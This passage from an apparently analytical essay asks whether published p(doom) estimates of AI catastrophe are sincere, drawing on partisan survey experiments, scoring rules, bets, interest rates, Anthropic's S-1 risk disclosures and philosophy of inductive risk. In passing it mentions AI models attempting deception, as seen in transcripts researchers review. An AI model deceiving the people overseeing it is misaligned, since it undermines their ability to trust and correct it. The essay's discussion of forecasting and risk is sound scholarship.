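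Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) ran similar experiments in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (a different Bullock analysed the AIMS survey). They measured the distance between the parties' average answers as a percentage of the answer scale. The economic questions in the table are from Prior and colleagues and the political ones from Bullock and colleagues, as Malka and Adelman summarise them.

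| Questions | Inducement | Partisan gap without it | Partisan gap with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic, 2004 | $1 per correct answer | 12.9 | 8.1 |
| Economic, 2008 | $2 per correct answer | 9.9 | 3.8 |
| Economic, 2008 | Appeal to answer accurately | 9.9 | 3.4 |
| Political, first experiment | Entries in a draw for a $200 gift certificate | 11.8 | 5.3 |
| Political, second experiment | Payment for correct answers | 14.5 | 5.8 |
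| Political, second experiment | Payment for correct answers and for "don't know" | 14.5 | 2.8 |

Small rewards removed between a third and four-fifths of the gap. In the 2008 survey, a message in red type asking people to be accurate worked about as well as a two-dollar reward, but a similar appeal made no significant difference in Bullock and colleagues' first experiment.

These results don't show that people had been lying. The median participant in the 2008 survey spent 9 seconds on a screen without an inducement, 22 seconds after the appeal and 30 seconds when money was at stake. Many may have given the first answer that suited their party and thought about the question only when they had a reason to. When "don't know" also earned money, people chose it nearly half the time, which suggests that many had no real belief to misreport. Some may have been guessing sincerely, assuming that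 things go badly when the other party governs. Similarly, someone who has never thought about p(doom) may come up with a number on the spot that matches their feelings about AI.

Payment could also lead someone who distrusts government statistics to report what they expect the researcher to count as correct. Malka and Adelman think this may explain part of the reduction in some cases. They note that payment brought the parties closer together in Bullock and colleagues' study without making their answers more accurate. In Prior and colleagues' surveys, by contrast, the share of correct answers rose from 32% to 37%.

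Americans don't argue about most of these questions, and payment works less well on the ones they do argue about. Mentioning President Bush in the question halved the effect of Prior and colleagues' inducements. On issues such as climate science and illegal voting, where the parties were often 30 to 50 points apart, payment removed about a third of the gap, and on the origins and dangers of COVID-19 it removed none. Berinsky (2017), in *Telling the truth about believing the lies?*, also tried to reduce expressive answers about political rumours, such as the claim that Barack Obama is a Muslim, and concluded that few endorsements were insincere.

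Some people clearly say things they know to be false. When researchers showed Americans photographs of the crowds at two presidential inaugurations, 15% of Donald Trump's voters said that the visibly smaller crowd, from his inauguration, was the larger one, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters. Those 15% can hardly have believed their answer, but the other 85% of Trump's voters gave an answer that did not flatter him.

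Forecasting questions resemble p(doom) more than factual questions do, and nobody can look up the answers. The evidence on whether people answer them sincerely is mixed. PsyPost reports that the political scientist Matthew Graham paid people for correct economic forecasts after a Trump election victory and found no evidence of expressive responding. But in inflation forecasts, payment has reduced the partisan gap by about 70%.

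Across all the American experiments that paid for correct answers, payment reduced partisan bias by about a third on average. Even a reduction of half would leave most of the well-known disagreement about AI in place. A p(doom) of 15% implies odds about 1,800 times those implied by 0.01%, and halving that gap on a logarithmic scale would still leave the higher odds 42 times the lower. People who publish their estimates may have more bias to remove than ordinary respondents, though. Prior and colleagues found that the most politically knowledgeable partisans were the most biased without an inducement, and that this difference disappeared with one.

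Expressive answers can also make belief and policy look more closely connected in surveys than they are. Someone who wants AI banned, for example, might tick "likely" for extinction to show how strongly they feel. Bullock and colleagues found something similar with votes, in that people's unpaid answers predicted how they voted much better than their paid answers did. Malka and Adelman take this as a sign that unpaid answers capture the loyalty that drives political behaviour. On that view, a stated p(doom) could be a good guide to how a person will vote on AI even if it is a poor guide to their credence.

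### Why nobody can pay for the right answer about extinction

An experimenter who offered money for accurate estimates of extinction would do worse than fail to elicit honest ones. Suppose a person whose credence is p reports q. They will receive 100(1 − q²) dollars if humanity survives to a certain date and 100(1 − (1 − q)²) dollars if it doesn't. For an ordinary event, this formula rewards reporting q = p. But nobody can collect the second payment, so the expected value of the money they can spend is

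100(1 − p)(1 − q²),

which is highest at q = 0 for any p below 1. Someone who thinks extinction as likely as not would earn most by reporting zero. A panel paid in this way would move towards LeCun's estimate, and the experimenter might mistake this for people admitting what they had believed all along.

Reciprocal scoring avoids this problem, but respondents' only task is then to guess the accepted answer, so the objection to the earlier experiments applies here too.

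### Who gains from a high or low number

People who warn of AI catastrophe can gain funding and attention from a high p(doom), while those who offer reassurance can gain profits and lighter rules from a low one. AI companies don't fit neatly into either group, because critics also accuse them of exaggerating the danger for commercial reasons.

The companies' behaviour in 2026 fits several of these accounts. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, reports that within a fortnight in June both companies published papers calling for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to go public. The warnings may have been advertising, or the companies may have believed them but thought that stopping alone would only hand the lead to a competitor. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considered it risky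 to race towards AI that builds its own successors. He favoured voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules that might apply to every company. Someone sincerely worried about AI would want such rules, but so would an established firm hoping to keep newcomers out.

A warning is evidence of exaggeration only if companies that exaggerate are more likely to give it than honest ones. If a company with a motive to exaggerate and an honest, worried company each have an 80% chance of warning about extinction, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the warning should not change anyone's opinion about whether the company is exaggerating. Some critics would also have taken silence as proof that the company was hiding the danger to protect its profits. Since they would attribute both a warning and silence to incentives, neither is evidence for their explanation.

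Better evidence would be a stated probability that changed when a person's incentives changed but the facts known about AI did not. For instance, a researcher's p(doom) might fall after they joined an AI company and received shares, or rise when they began applying for safety grants. A few such cases would prove little, because people also change jobs when they change their minds. But a consistent pattern across many people would be hard to explain without the incentive.

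Statements against a speaker's interest are the next best evidence of sincerity. Hubinger gave his figure of more than 10% within a decade while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, his colleague Samuel Marks, speaking in a personal capacity, said AI developers think that what they are building "could cause human extinction" and named commercial pressure among the reasons they carry on. His remarks did little to promote his employer. The statements do less to rule out a policy motive, because someone who wants the whole industry to slow down has a reason to say alarming things even when doing so hurts their own interests.

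#### Public and anonymous numbers

Anonymity removes most of the incentive for strategic misreporting, so a large difference between public and anonymous estimates would be a reason to suspect it. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's anonymous median of 20–25% was close to the public estimates of Bengio and Amodei. The sceptics' median was at least ten times LeCun's public figure but still only about 1/200 of the concerned group's, so the two groups evidently disagree even when their answers are anonymous.

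This comparison is rough. The organisers picked the concerned group partly because they expected high estimates, and the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5%, well below the figures in most of the famous warnings. More importantly, the public and private numbers come from different people. Showing that someone adjusts a number for the public would require both numbers from that person, and no published study seems to have collected them. Even then, someone who has said 20% on television for years may repeat it in private out of habit.

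#### What Anthropic told investors

A company must publish a prospectus, called an S-1, before it first sells shares to the American public. The S-1 lists the risks to investors' money, and shareholders can sue over what it leaves out. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the lawyers would word the risk of ending civilisation. Anthropic's S-1 appeared on 26 October. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people within Anthropic share the concern.

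Anthropic wrote far more about risk in its IPO filing than companies usually do. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that its risk section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the risks filled 93 of 335 pages, while SpaceX's filled 38 of more than 250.

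But the length of a risk section is a poor measure of a company's alarm. The quantum-computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words, although its products are unlikely to end humanity, and much of Anthropic's section concerns ordinary matters such as keeping staff. Legal liability also discourages companies from omitting or understating risks much more than from listing too many or exaggerating them. The warning about humanity covers only what the technology "could" do, so it would be true whether the probability of catastrophe was 25% or 0.01%.

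Other readers thought that Anthropic had played the danger down in its IPO filing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and tries to sound normal. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. These complaints count somewhat against the advertising theory, because it would be odd for a company that talked about extinction mainly to impress investors to tone it down in a document written for them.

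The S-1's purpose may explain the difference in tone without implying that anyone was insincere. In a passage Ortutay quotes, Anthropic says its models might develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, and lists safety incidents, regulatory intervention and reputational harm as the consequences. The State of AI had predicted such a "translation", because securities law has no settled language for a disaster in which investors lose more than their money. Hubinger's "more than 10%" and the S-1's "could" are therefore compatible. Since no shareholder would survive extinction to sue, liability also gives a company no direct reason to be accurate about that risk.

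### Bets, loans and savings

People's behaviour sometimes confirms that they mean what they say. In April 2020, Democrats predicted more COVID-19 cases than Republicans did, and paying people for accurate predictions did not narrow the gap. Malka and Adelman recount that mobile phone location data also showed less social distancing in Republican-voting counties. People were acting on their stated beliefs, or at least on the loyalties behind them.

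The economist Tyler Cowen has repeatedly put a similar test to people who predict an AI catastrophe by asking whether they are betting against the stock market. If they really expect disaster and others don't, they should think shares are overpriced. Short sellers profit when prices fall, so a forecaster's failure to sell short might suggest that they don't believe their own number.

However, a short seller profits only if prices fall while there is still time to spend the money. Many people with a high p(doom) expect AI to become extremely profitable before it becomes deadly. Shares would then rise, perhaps ruining the short seller, and the catastrophe might come too suddenly for prices to fall. Someone who expects this could sensibly own shares in AI companies. Cowen's challenge is fairer to people who expect the public to see the disaster coming, because investors would then sell before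 it happened.

The same difficulty affects any attempt to infer a belief from a bet. Economists call a person's preferences state-dependent when the value of money to them depends on what happens. Let m be the value of an extra dollar after a catastrophe, relative to its value without one. A person with credence p will then bet small sums on the catastrophe at odds of up to

m × p / (1 − p).

An observer can infer from a bet only the product of p, the bettor's probability of catastrophe, and m, the value of money after a catastrophe relative to its value without one. After extinction m is 0, so a person with any p below 1 should refuse a bet that pays out then. If people survive the catastrophe, m could be above or below 1. Suppose p is 5%. If money would be three times as valuable afterwards because the survivors are destitute, the person bets like someone at 14% who values money equally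 in both cases. If money would be worth only a tenth of its value without a catastrophe because there is little left to buy, the same person bets like someone at 0.5%.

#### A bet paid in advance

Paying the pessimist first partly solves the problem, because the pessimist can spend the money before the predicted catastrophe. In January 2017 Bryan Caplan, an economist and a colleague of Cowen's at George Mason University, gave Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not wiped out humanity by the start of 2030.

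Because the bet is also a loan, accepting it does not imply a credence of at least 50%, even though the pessimist receives half of what he may have to repay. Doubling a debt over 13 years means paying interest of about 5.5% a year above inflation, which is less than many people pay on a credit card. Someone who would otherwise have borrowed at that rate should accept even if they think extinction almost impossible. Someone who could safely earn 2% a year above inflation would need to put aside about $155 to be sure of repaying the $200, so they should accept only if they put the chance of extinction by 2030 above about 35%.

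The stake was also small for both men. Yudkowsky joked that he was trying to use Caplan's habit of winning bets to save the world. The bet is mild evidence that Yudkowsky was willing to lose money and some of his reputation over his prediction, but it can't show whether his credence was 40% or 95%.

#### Interest rates

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish applied this reasoning to whole economies in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). People who expect to be much richer have less need to save, and people who expect to be dead have less reason to. In either case they should save less and borrow more, which raises interest rates. In a standard model, the interest rate after inflation is

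r = ρ + δ + γg,

where ρ is people's impatience, δ the yearly chance of extinction, g the expected growth of consumption per person, and γ a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Chow and colleagues argued that long-term rates were too low for investors to be expecting either an AI boom or an AI catastrophe in the next few decades.

The argument is stronger against an expected boom than against a moderate p(doom). With γ = 1, expecting growth to rise from 2% to 12% a year adds 10 percentage points to the interest rate. A 10% chance of extinction within a decade adds only about one point, and a 1% chance adds about a tenth of a point. Government borrowing or a change in inflation risk could easily hide effects of that size. A high rate would also be ambiguous, because expecting either rapid growth or extinction raises it.

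Interest rates are little evidence of any one person's sincerity, since they reflect the views of investors in general. Hubinger may mean what he says even if most bondholders have never considered it. The argument does suggest that a sincere pessimist could borrow long-term at a fixed rate and spend the money now. That would be worthwhile even if the pessimist is right, provided a bank will lend to them and there is something they want to buy.

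#### Saving for a retirement that may not come

Outsiders sometimes ask why people with a high p(doom) still pay into a pension. Suppose a person divides a sum between the present and retirement, earns no interest, and gets the same satisfaction from each doubling of spending in either period. If they are certain to reach retirement, they should save half. If AI has a 20% chance of killing them first, they should save 44%, and if it has a 95% chance, less than 5%. Full pension contributions are therefore hard to reconcile with a claimed 95% chance of catastrophe soon. At 20%, the reduction in saving is so small that ordinary caution or generous employer contributions could hide it.

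Other beliefs about AI complicate the calculation. A person who expects to lose their job to AI if there is no catastrophe has a reason to save more, and one who expects AI to make everyone rich has a reason to save less. Someone who cares mainly about preventing the catastrophe may give their money to safety research and have little in the bank whether they put the risk at 5% or 50%. One would have to know what a person wants money for, and how much it would be worth to them in each of these futures, to infer their credence from their bank balance.

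## Whether a probability can be free of values

Critics who accuse people of fitting their p(doom) to their politics assume that those people could have given a number unaffected by politics. Philosophers of science have disputed that assumption since the 1940s. If values influence every scientific judgement about something dangerous, policy stakes will influence even a careful and sincere estimate, and critics have to explain which influences are improper.

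### The argument from inductive risk

Inductive risk is the chance of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, used it to argue that science cannot do without values:

1. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain.
3. So anyone who accepts a hypothesis has decided that the evidence is strong enough.
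4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. How bad a mistake would be is an ethical question.
6. So scientists make ethical judgements in the course of doing science.

Rudner compared testing a drug for poison with testing a batch of belt buckles for defects. Suppose that wrongly accepting a hypothesis does harm a and wrongly rejecting it does harm b. Accepting it is better on average when its probability exceeds a / (a + b). If selling a poisonous drug is 999 times as bad as throwing away a safe one, the tester should be 99.9% sure that it is safe. If selling bad buckles is only four times as bad as scrapping good ones, 80% is enough. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves this.

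Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, used research on dioxin, an industrial pollutant, to show that such decisions come up long before anyone accepts a conclusion. In a study published in 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin for two years and looked for tumours in slides of their livers. Other pathologists re-examined the same slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry, and the three counts differed. The seven pathologists in the 1990 review disagreed enough to resort to a majority vote. Treating every borderline growth as harmless makes dioxin look safer and may expose the public to more of it, while treating them all as cancer protects the public but may burden industry needlessly.

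AI researchers also face borderline cases. Someone who reads a model's transcripts to count its attempts at deception has to decide whether to count the ambiguous ones, and any p(doom) that relies on the count will partly reflect that decision.

### Leaving the decision to others

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, denied that scientists should accept hypotheses at all. Suppose tests make it 99% likely that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. That might be enough for a vet inoculating pet monkeys but not for a doctor inoculating children. A scientist who simply accepts or rejects the hypothesis will give one of them the wrong advice. A scientist who reports 99% lets each decide according to how bad a mistake would be.

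P(doom) suits this division of labour between expert and legislator. A legislator can use the same probability when considering an inexpensive reporting rule or a worldwide halt, because the legislator weighs the benefits and drawbacks of each measure separately. On Jeffrey's view, an expert who adjusts the probability to suit either measure is making a value judgment that should be left to the legislator.

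Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 99% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99%, and could be wrong about that too. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he counted the objection among the most serious to his view, and conceded that the difficulties might be fatal to it.

Rudner's rejoinder seems strongest when people's evidence does not single out a number and they have to settle on one in order to answer. By contrast, someone who says that a fair die has a one-in-six chance of landing on six has nothing to decide, and someone with a definite credence of 5% can report it as a fact about their own mind.

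### One number from a wide range

An expert's evidence about AI catastrophe might be compatible with any probability from 0.1% to 20%, even though the expert has to give a single number. If the expert knew how likely each value in the range was, the rules of probability would make the answer the weighted average, but the evidence does not supply the weights. Treating intervals of equal width as equally likely gives an average of 10%, while treating intervals whose endpoints have the same ratio as equally likely gives 3.8%. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, warns that averages are misleading when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. Bates calculated a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but preferred to say that the risk is more likely than not to be under 3%.

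The expert could also choose by asking which mistake would be worse. Suppose that each tenfold overstatement costs a, through needless restrictions, and each tenfold understatement costs b, through warnings that come too late. A number placed a fraction t of the way up the range, measured in ratios, risks a loss proportional to ta if it is too high and (1 − t)b if it is too low. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at t = b / (a + b). (Jeffrey thought this rule, known as minimax, too cautious for general use but sensible in some conditions.)

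| The expert's view of mistakes | Position in the range | Reported probability |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms are four times as bad as missed warnings | 20% of the way up | 0.29% |
| Both are equally bad | halfway | 1.4% |
| Missed warnings are four times as bad as false alarms | 80% of the way up | 6.9% |

The highest and lowest answers differ by a factor of 24, although the evidence is the same and nobody has lied. But a high or low number is not proof of this kind of caution. Majszak (2025) uses examples from climate science in *Beyond Values* to show that experts also resolve uncertainty through intuition and tacit knowledge.

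An expert who chooses this way can mislead a legislator who doesn't know this. The legislator will multiply the reported probability by the size of the loss. If the expert has already raised the number from 1.4% to 6.9% because missing a catastrophe would be terrible, the loss is counted twice.

How bad a false alarm is also depends on what one thinks of the remedy. Someone who would welcome a pause even if AI were harmless sees no harm in pausing by mistake, so *a* is zero and the rule gives 20%. Someone who thinks a pause would be ruinous sets *a* very high and ends up close to 0.1%. The argument from inductive risk could therefore excuse much of what critics on both sides complain about, provided the stated probability stays within the range.

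### Reporting the range

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) argues that scientists can keep values out of their findings by stating their uncertainty, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. They can give a range without choosing a point in it, call an outcome possible or unlikely, or say what follows if a certain assumption holds. Betz wants this partly so that elected institutions, rather than a handful of experts, set a society's goals.

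Douglas has replied that scientists must still judge whether their statement of uncertainty is accurate enough. An expert who reports 0.1–20% has decided against 0.01–50%, which is less likely to be wrong but less useful. Similarly, Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) hold in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* that no formal method can resolve all the trade-offs in research. This is a fair objection to the claim that a range is entirely free of values. But a range such as 0.1–20% shows how much is unsettled, unlike a single figure such as 6.9%.

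Advisers can't always choose how to report. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion partly by generalising his assumption about the form in which scientists must report their results. At the Harvard event on AI risk, for example, audience members had to choose one of seven bands, even if their range covered several.

#### Imprecise probabilities

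Some philosophers think the credence itself can be a range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a person's belief as a committee in which each member holds a precise probability and revises it by Bayes' rule.

A well-known example uses an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Someone who maximises expected winnings could not make both choices using a single set of probabilities, because the first implies that red is likelier than blue and the second implies the reverse. Both choices can be explained as a dislike of unknown odds if the person is modelled as a committee whose members all give red a probability of one third but give blue anything from zero to two thirds.

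All the probabilities in the expert's range, from 0.1% to 20%, would lead to the same decision about a very cheap measure, and likewise about a very costly one. But if a measure is worth taking only when the probability exceeds 3%, the decision depends on which probability is used. Somebody then has to decide how much caution is appropriate, and that value judgement is made openly, as Jeffrey wanted.

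Evidence can still move a range. A report three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not would shift a range of 0.1–20% to about 0.3–43%. But the same report would leave a range of 0–100% unchanged, so an expert who claims to know nothing can still err by failing to learn from evidence. In *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, Rinard objects on such grounds to the view that people without evidence should spread their credence over the whole interval, because in some cases they could then never learn from experience.

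#### Belief and plausibility

CSET proposes asking for belief and plausibility as well as probability. Belief, in its technical sense, is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. If you have seen only three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank, your belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because you know of one star. Its plausibility is 4/6, because the three hidden sides could also have stars. The probability estimated from the sides you have seen is 1/3.

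Experts who give the same probability of AI catastrophe can differ in belief and plausibility. One who says 25% may have strong evidence on both sides and no ignorance, so belief and plausibility are also 25%. Another may know almost nothing, with a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%. CSET also points out that the sceptics and the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration, who gave 0.1% and 25%, could in principle have had the same belief in catastrophe. They would then have disagreed about how strong the evidence against it was.

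The method has problems of its own. CSET acknowledges that these numbers also attempt to quantify the unknowable, and that different rules for combining experts' judgments give different results. Its formula for the probability divides the evidence for a catastrophe by the total evidence for and against, leaving out the share assigned to ignorance. If the hypothetical expert's 0.1% is belief and the 20% is plausibility, the evidence against is 80% and the formula gives 0.12%, near the bottom of the range. CSET does not treat belief and plausibility as bounds on the probability in every case, but the example shows that a technical-looking conversion can also determine which point in the range is reported. Campaigners could exploit the method too, by quoting whichever of the two figures suited them.

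### Whether policymakers should use such numbers at all

A more radical response is to keep these probabilities out of policy. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways:

- From past cases, as insurers do with car accidents. But nothing sufficiently like extinction from AI has happened.
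- From a reliable theory, as astronomers can do in part for asteroid impacts. But no such theory covers technological progress and governance.
- From personal judgement. But without past cases or a theory this is guesswork, and in the 2022 tournament the middle half of AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%.

A good forecasting record does not solve the problem, because it shows almost nothing about how someone handles very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Showing with 95% confidence that the first is better would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. A cautious expert could round up small risks for a lifetime without visibly damaging their record.

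Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of extinction probabilities, because a liberal state owes people a justification for limiting their freedom. They think it should prefer policies that make sense across a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities as a complement to scenario planning and a way of holding forecasters to account for their predictions about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasts of progress, so this defence leaves most of their objection to extinction forecasts unanswered.

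A stronger reply is that a government cannot avoid acting on some view of the risk. If a measure is worth taking at any probability above 3%, a government that rejects it acts as if the risk were below 3%. One reader of the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it, though Narayanan and Kapoor say they probably would.

However, the government does not have to believe that the risk is below 3%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the objection that choices do not always reveal preferences, since an undecided person still has to do something. A government might also reject the measure because it considers the justification inadequate, whatever the risk. The reply shows that doing nothing is not neutral, but not that people who refuse to give a number secretly have one.

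Narayanan and Kapoor don't examine why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a judgement about which mistake is worse. Someone who feared missed warnings more would place the burden on AI developers. Refusing to use probabilities therefore doesn't avoid the question of inductive risk, although Narayanan and Kapoor at least answer it openly.

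### Which influences are acceptable

People's values affect what they count as a catastrophe before they estimate its probability. Some include permanent disempowerment, and their higher estimates are not a sign of bias if they state their definition. Values also properly influence what people study. Worried researchers will and should look for dangerous behaviour in AI systems, but anyone who bases an estimate on their findings should allow for evidence that nobody looked for.

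Picking a point within a range is acceptable if the speaker discloses the range and the reason. An expert might say, "My range is 0.1% to 20%, and I say 7% because I'd rather raise a false alarm than miss a warning." A listener with other priorities can then substitute a different number. Rudner thought objectivity consisted at least partly in being this precise about one's value judgements. The expert should also give the same number whichever remedy is under discussion, because whoever decides on the remedy will already be weighing its drawbacks.

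Douglas's account rules out changing the range because of the remedy. It allows values to help decide how much evidence is enough, but not to serve as evidence, and Douglas says that wanting something to be true remains a bad argument for it. Opponents of a ban make that mistake if they have learned nothing new about AI but lower the top of the range out of solution aversion. Supporters make the same mistake if, with no new information, they raise the bottom from 0.1% to 10% because they favor the ban.

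## Asking so that belief and advocacy come apart

Someone who lowers their estimate to help defeat a ban may give the same number as someone who sincerely thinks the danger is small. A researcher can't tell them apart from the number alone, but can keep the evidence the same, change the payment, the audience or the wording, and see whether the answer changes. Every such method removes some influences on a stated probability and leaves others.

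### Paying for accuracy

A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best-paid answer for people who care only about the payment, but an advocate also cares what the number does. Suppose a person with credence p reports q. Under a quadratic score, they pay a penalty of k(1 − q)² if the event happens and kq² if it doesn't, so their expected penalty is

k[p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = k(q − p)² + kp(1 − p).

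Only the first term depends on the report, and it is smallest when q = p. Now suppose that the person also gains b for each unit of stated probability, perhaps because a higher number helps their campaign. They will choose the q that maximises

bq − k(q − p)².

The derivative, b − 2k(q − p), is zero when

q = p + b / (2k).

With k = 1, the person reports p + b/2, so someone with a credence of 5% and b = 0.1 reports 10%. An opponent of regulation gains from a lower number, so their b is negative. With b = −0.1 and a credence of 20%, they report 15%. The distortion is the same number of percentage points at any credence (unless the report reaches 0 or 100%), so it matters most for small probabilities. Larger accuracy payments shrink the distortion, so the person with a credence of 5% reports 5.5% if k is 10 and 5.05% if k is 100.

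The payments needed can be very large. If a campaigner would give $1,000 to raise their published estimate by one percentage point, b is $100,000, and keeping the exaggeration to one point requires a k of $5 million. Reducing b is cheaper. In an anonymous survey of 1,000 people that publishes only the average, each answer has a thousandth of the influence, so b falls to $100 and a k of $5,000 would be enough.

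The scoring formula also affects how far a person's report departs from their belief. A logarithmic score is k times the logarithm of the probability the person gave to whatever happened, and it penalizes errors about small probabilities more heavily. With k = 1 and b = 0.1, the person who believes the probability is 5% would report about 5.5% instead of 10%.

Accuracy payments discourage strategic misreporting and expressive responding, which make q differ from p. They do much less to counter motivated reasoning and solution aversion, which change p itself. A person who has convinced themselves that the probability is 10% will report 10% however large k is, unless the payment makes them reconsider.

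Forecasters also have to receive the payment, and even if the catastrophe would leave them alive to collect it, they may have to wait decades. At an interest rate of 3%, a payment in 2100 is worth about a ninth as much as the same payment today, so it would allow nine times as much distortion.

### Scoring people against other people

Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait by comparing forecasts with other forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, describe this procedure:

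1. Recruit forecasters with strong records of accuracy.
2. Divide them into two teams that cannot communicate.
3. Ask each forecaster to predict the median forecast of the other team.
4. Pay each forecaster more, the smaller the squared distance between their prediction and that median.

A forecaster has to guess what careful people will conclude, and the best guide is usually the forecaster's own careful conclusion. But a group could also settle on an easy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize only if all three agree. They could win by all saying zero. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the research, and expect that anyone who does it will reach the same answer, they have to do it too to match her answer.

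Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers soon became known. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including the oil price and the temperature in Sydney. They were randomly assigned to three groups. One group could win money for forecasting close to the outcome, another for forecasting close to the predictions of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group only by lottery. On a scale where lower is better, the median error was −0.53 for the people predicting outcomes, −0.52 for those predicting the panel and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which scored the whole range of each forecast, the group predicting the panel did slightly worse than the group predicting outcomes.

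A second study shows that two teams can agree and both be wrong, and reciprocal scoring cannot penalise an error they share. In August 2020, two teams of accurate forecasters estimated how many American lives 13 COVID-19 policies would save, and their rankings of the policies correlated at 0.83. But their combined median forecast for American deaths in 2020 was about 280,000, and the official count was nearly 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, and the count had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September.

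It can even penalise the person who avoids the error. Suppose a forecaster privately estimates t and expects the other team's median to be m. If they give weight α to being right and weight π to winning the prize, their best report is

(αt + πm) / (α + π).

Someone who believes 10%, expects the others to say 1% and cares nine times as much about the prize as about being right will report 1.9%. Larger payments make an advocate more honest under an ordinary scoring rule, but here they move a dissenter's report closer to the crowd's. This conflict disappears in Karger and colleagues' model because everyone's information is right on average. Some forecasters did feel it, however. Of the 19 who completed an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 study, seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, with an average difference of about 15%. Four of the 19 said one reason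 was that they suspected the other team was biased.

The choice of panel could determine the reported probability of AI catastrophe. Someone paid to predict superforecasters' answers should report a much lower number than someone paid to predict AI safety researchers' answers, whatever either person believes. Karger and colleagues mention a variant, developed for disputes about China, in which forecasters predict the answers of several schools of thought. Applied to AI, this variant would identify the forecasters who understand both camps, but it wouldn't show which camp is right.

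Readers can also mistake a prediction about people for a prediction about the world. A discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which announced the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, records an example. The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that AI most closely matched a scenario of rapid progress. The institute first reported this as the probability of the scenario itself, and changed the wording after readers objected. The two are different because an expert could be certain that 23% of the panel will choose that scenario while also being certain that those people will be wrong.

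#### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed another method in 2004, the Bayesian truth serum, which needs no panel of proven forecasters. Respondents answer a multiple-choice question and also predict what percentage of people will choose each answer. An answer's score is

log(actual share / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. Suppose 30% of respondents say that the risk of an AI catastrophe is above 10%, and everyone had predicted that 20% would. That answer scores log(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, and the opposite answer scores log(0.70/0.80) = −0.13.

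The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes that the risk is above 10% will usually expect that belief to be more widespread than people who don't share it expect. They should therefore expect it to be more common than the average prediction, and so to score well. People who hold the opposite belief should expect the same of theirs. Each earns most, on average, by answering honestly, even if they know they are in a minority. (The full method also pays people for accurate predictions of the shares.)

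Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested this reward against a reward for exaggeration. They asked 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised, a third of which were made up. Some participants earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise. Some could win $25 if their truth-serum score was in the top third.

| Incentive | Invented items "recognised" |
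|---|---|
| Neither | 20% |
| 10 cents per item | 42% |
| Truth serum | 14% |
| Both | 14% |

In another experiment, Weaver and Prelec paid people by their scores without explaining how the payments worked. Participants still claimed to recognize fewer invented items as the survey went on, presumably because they noticed that these claims lost them money.

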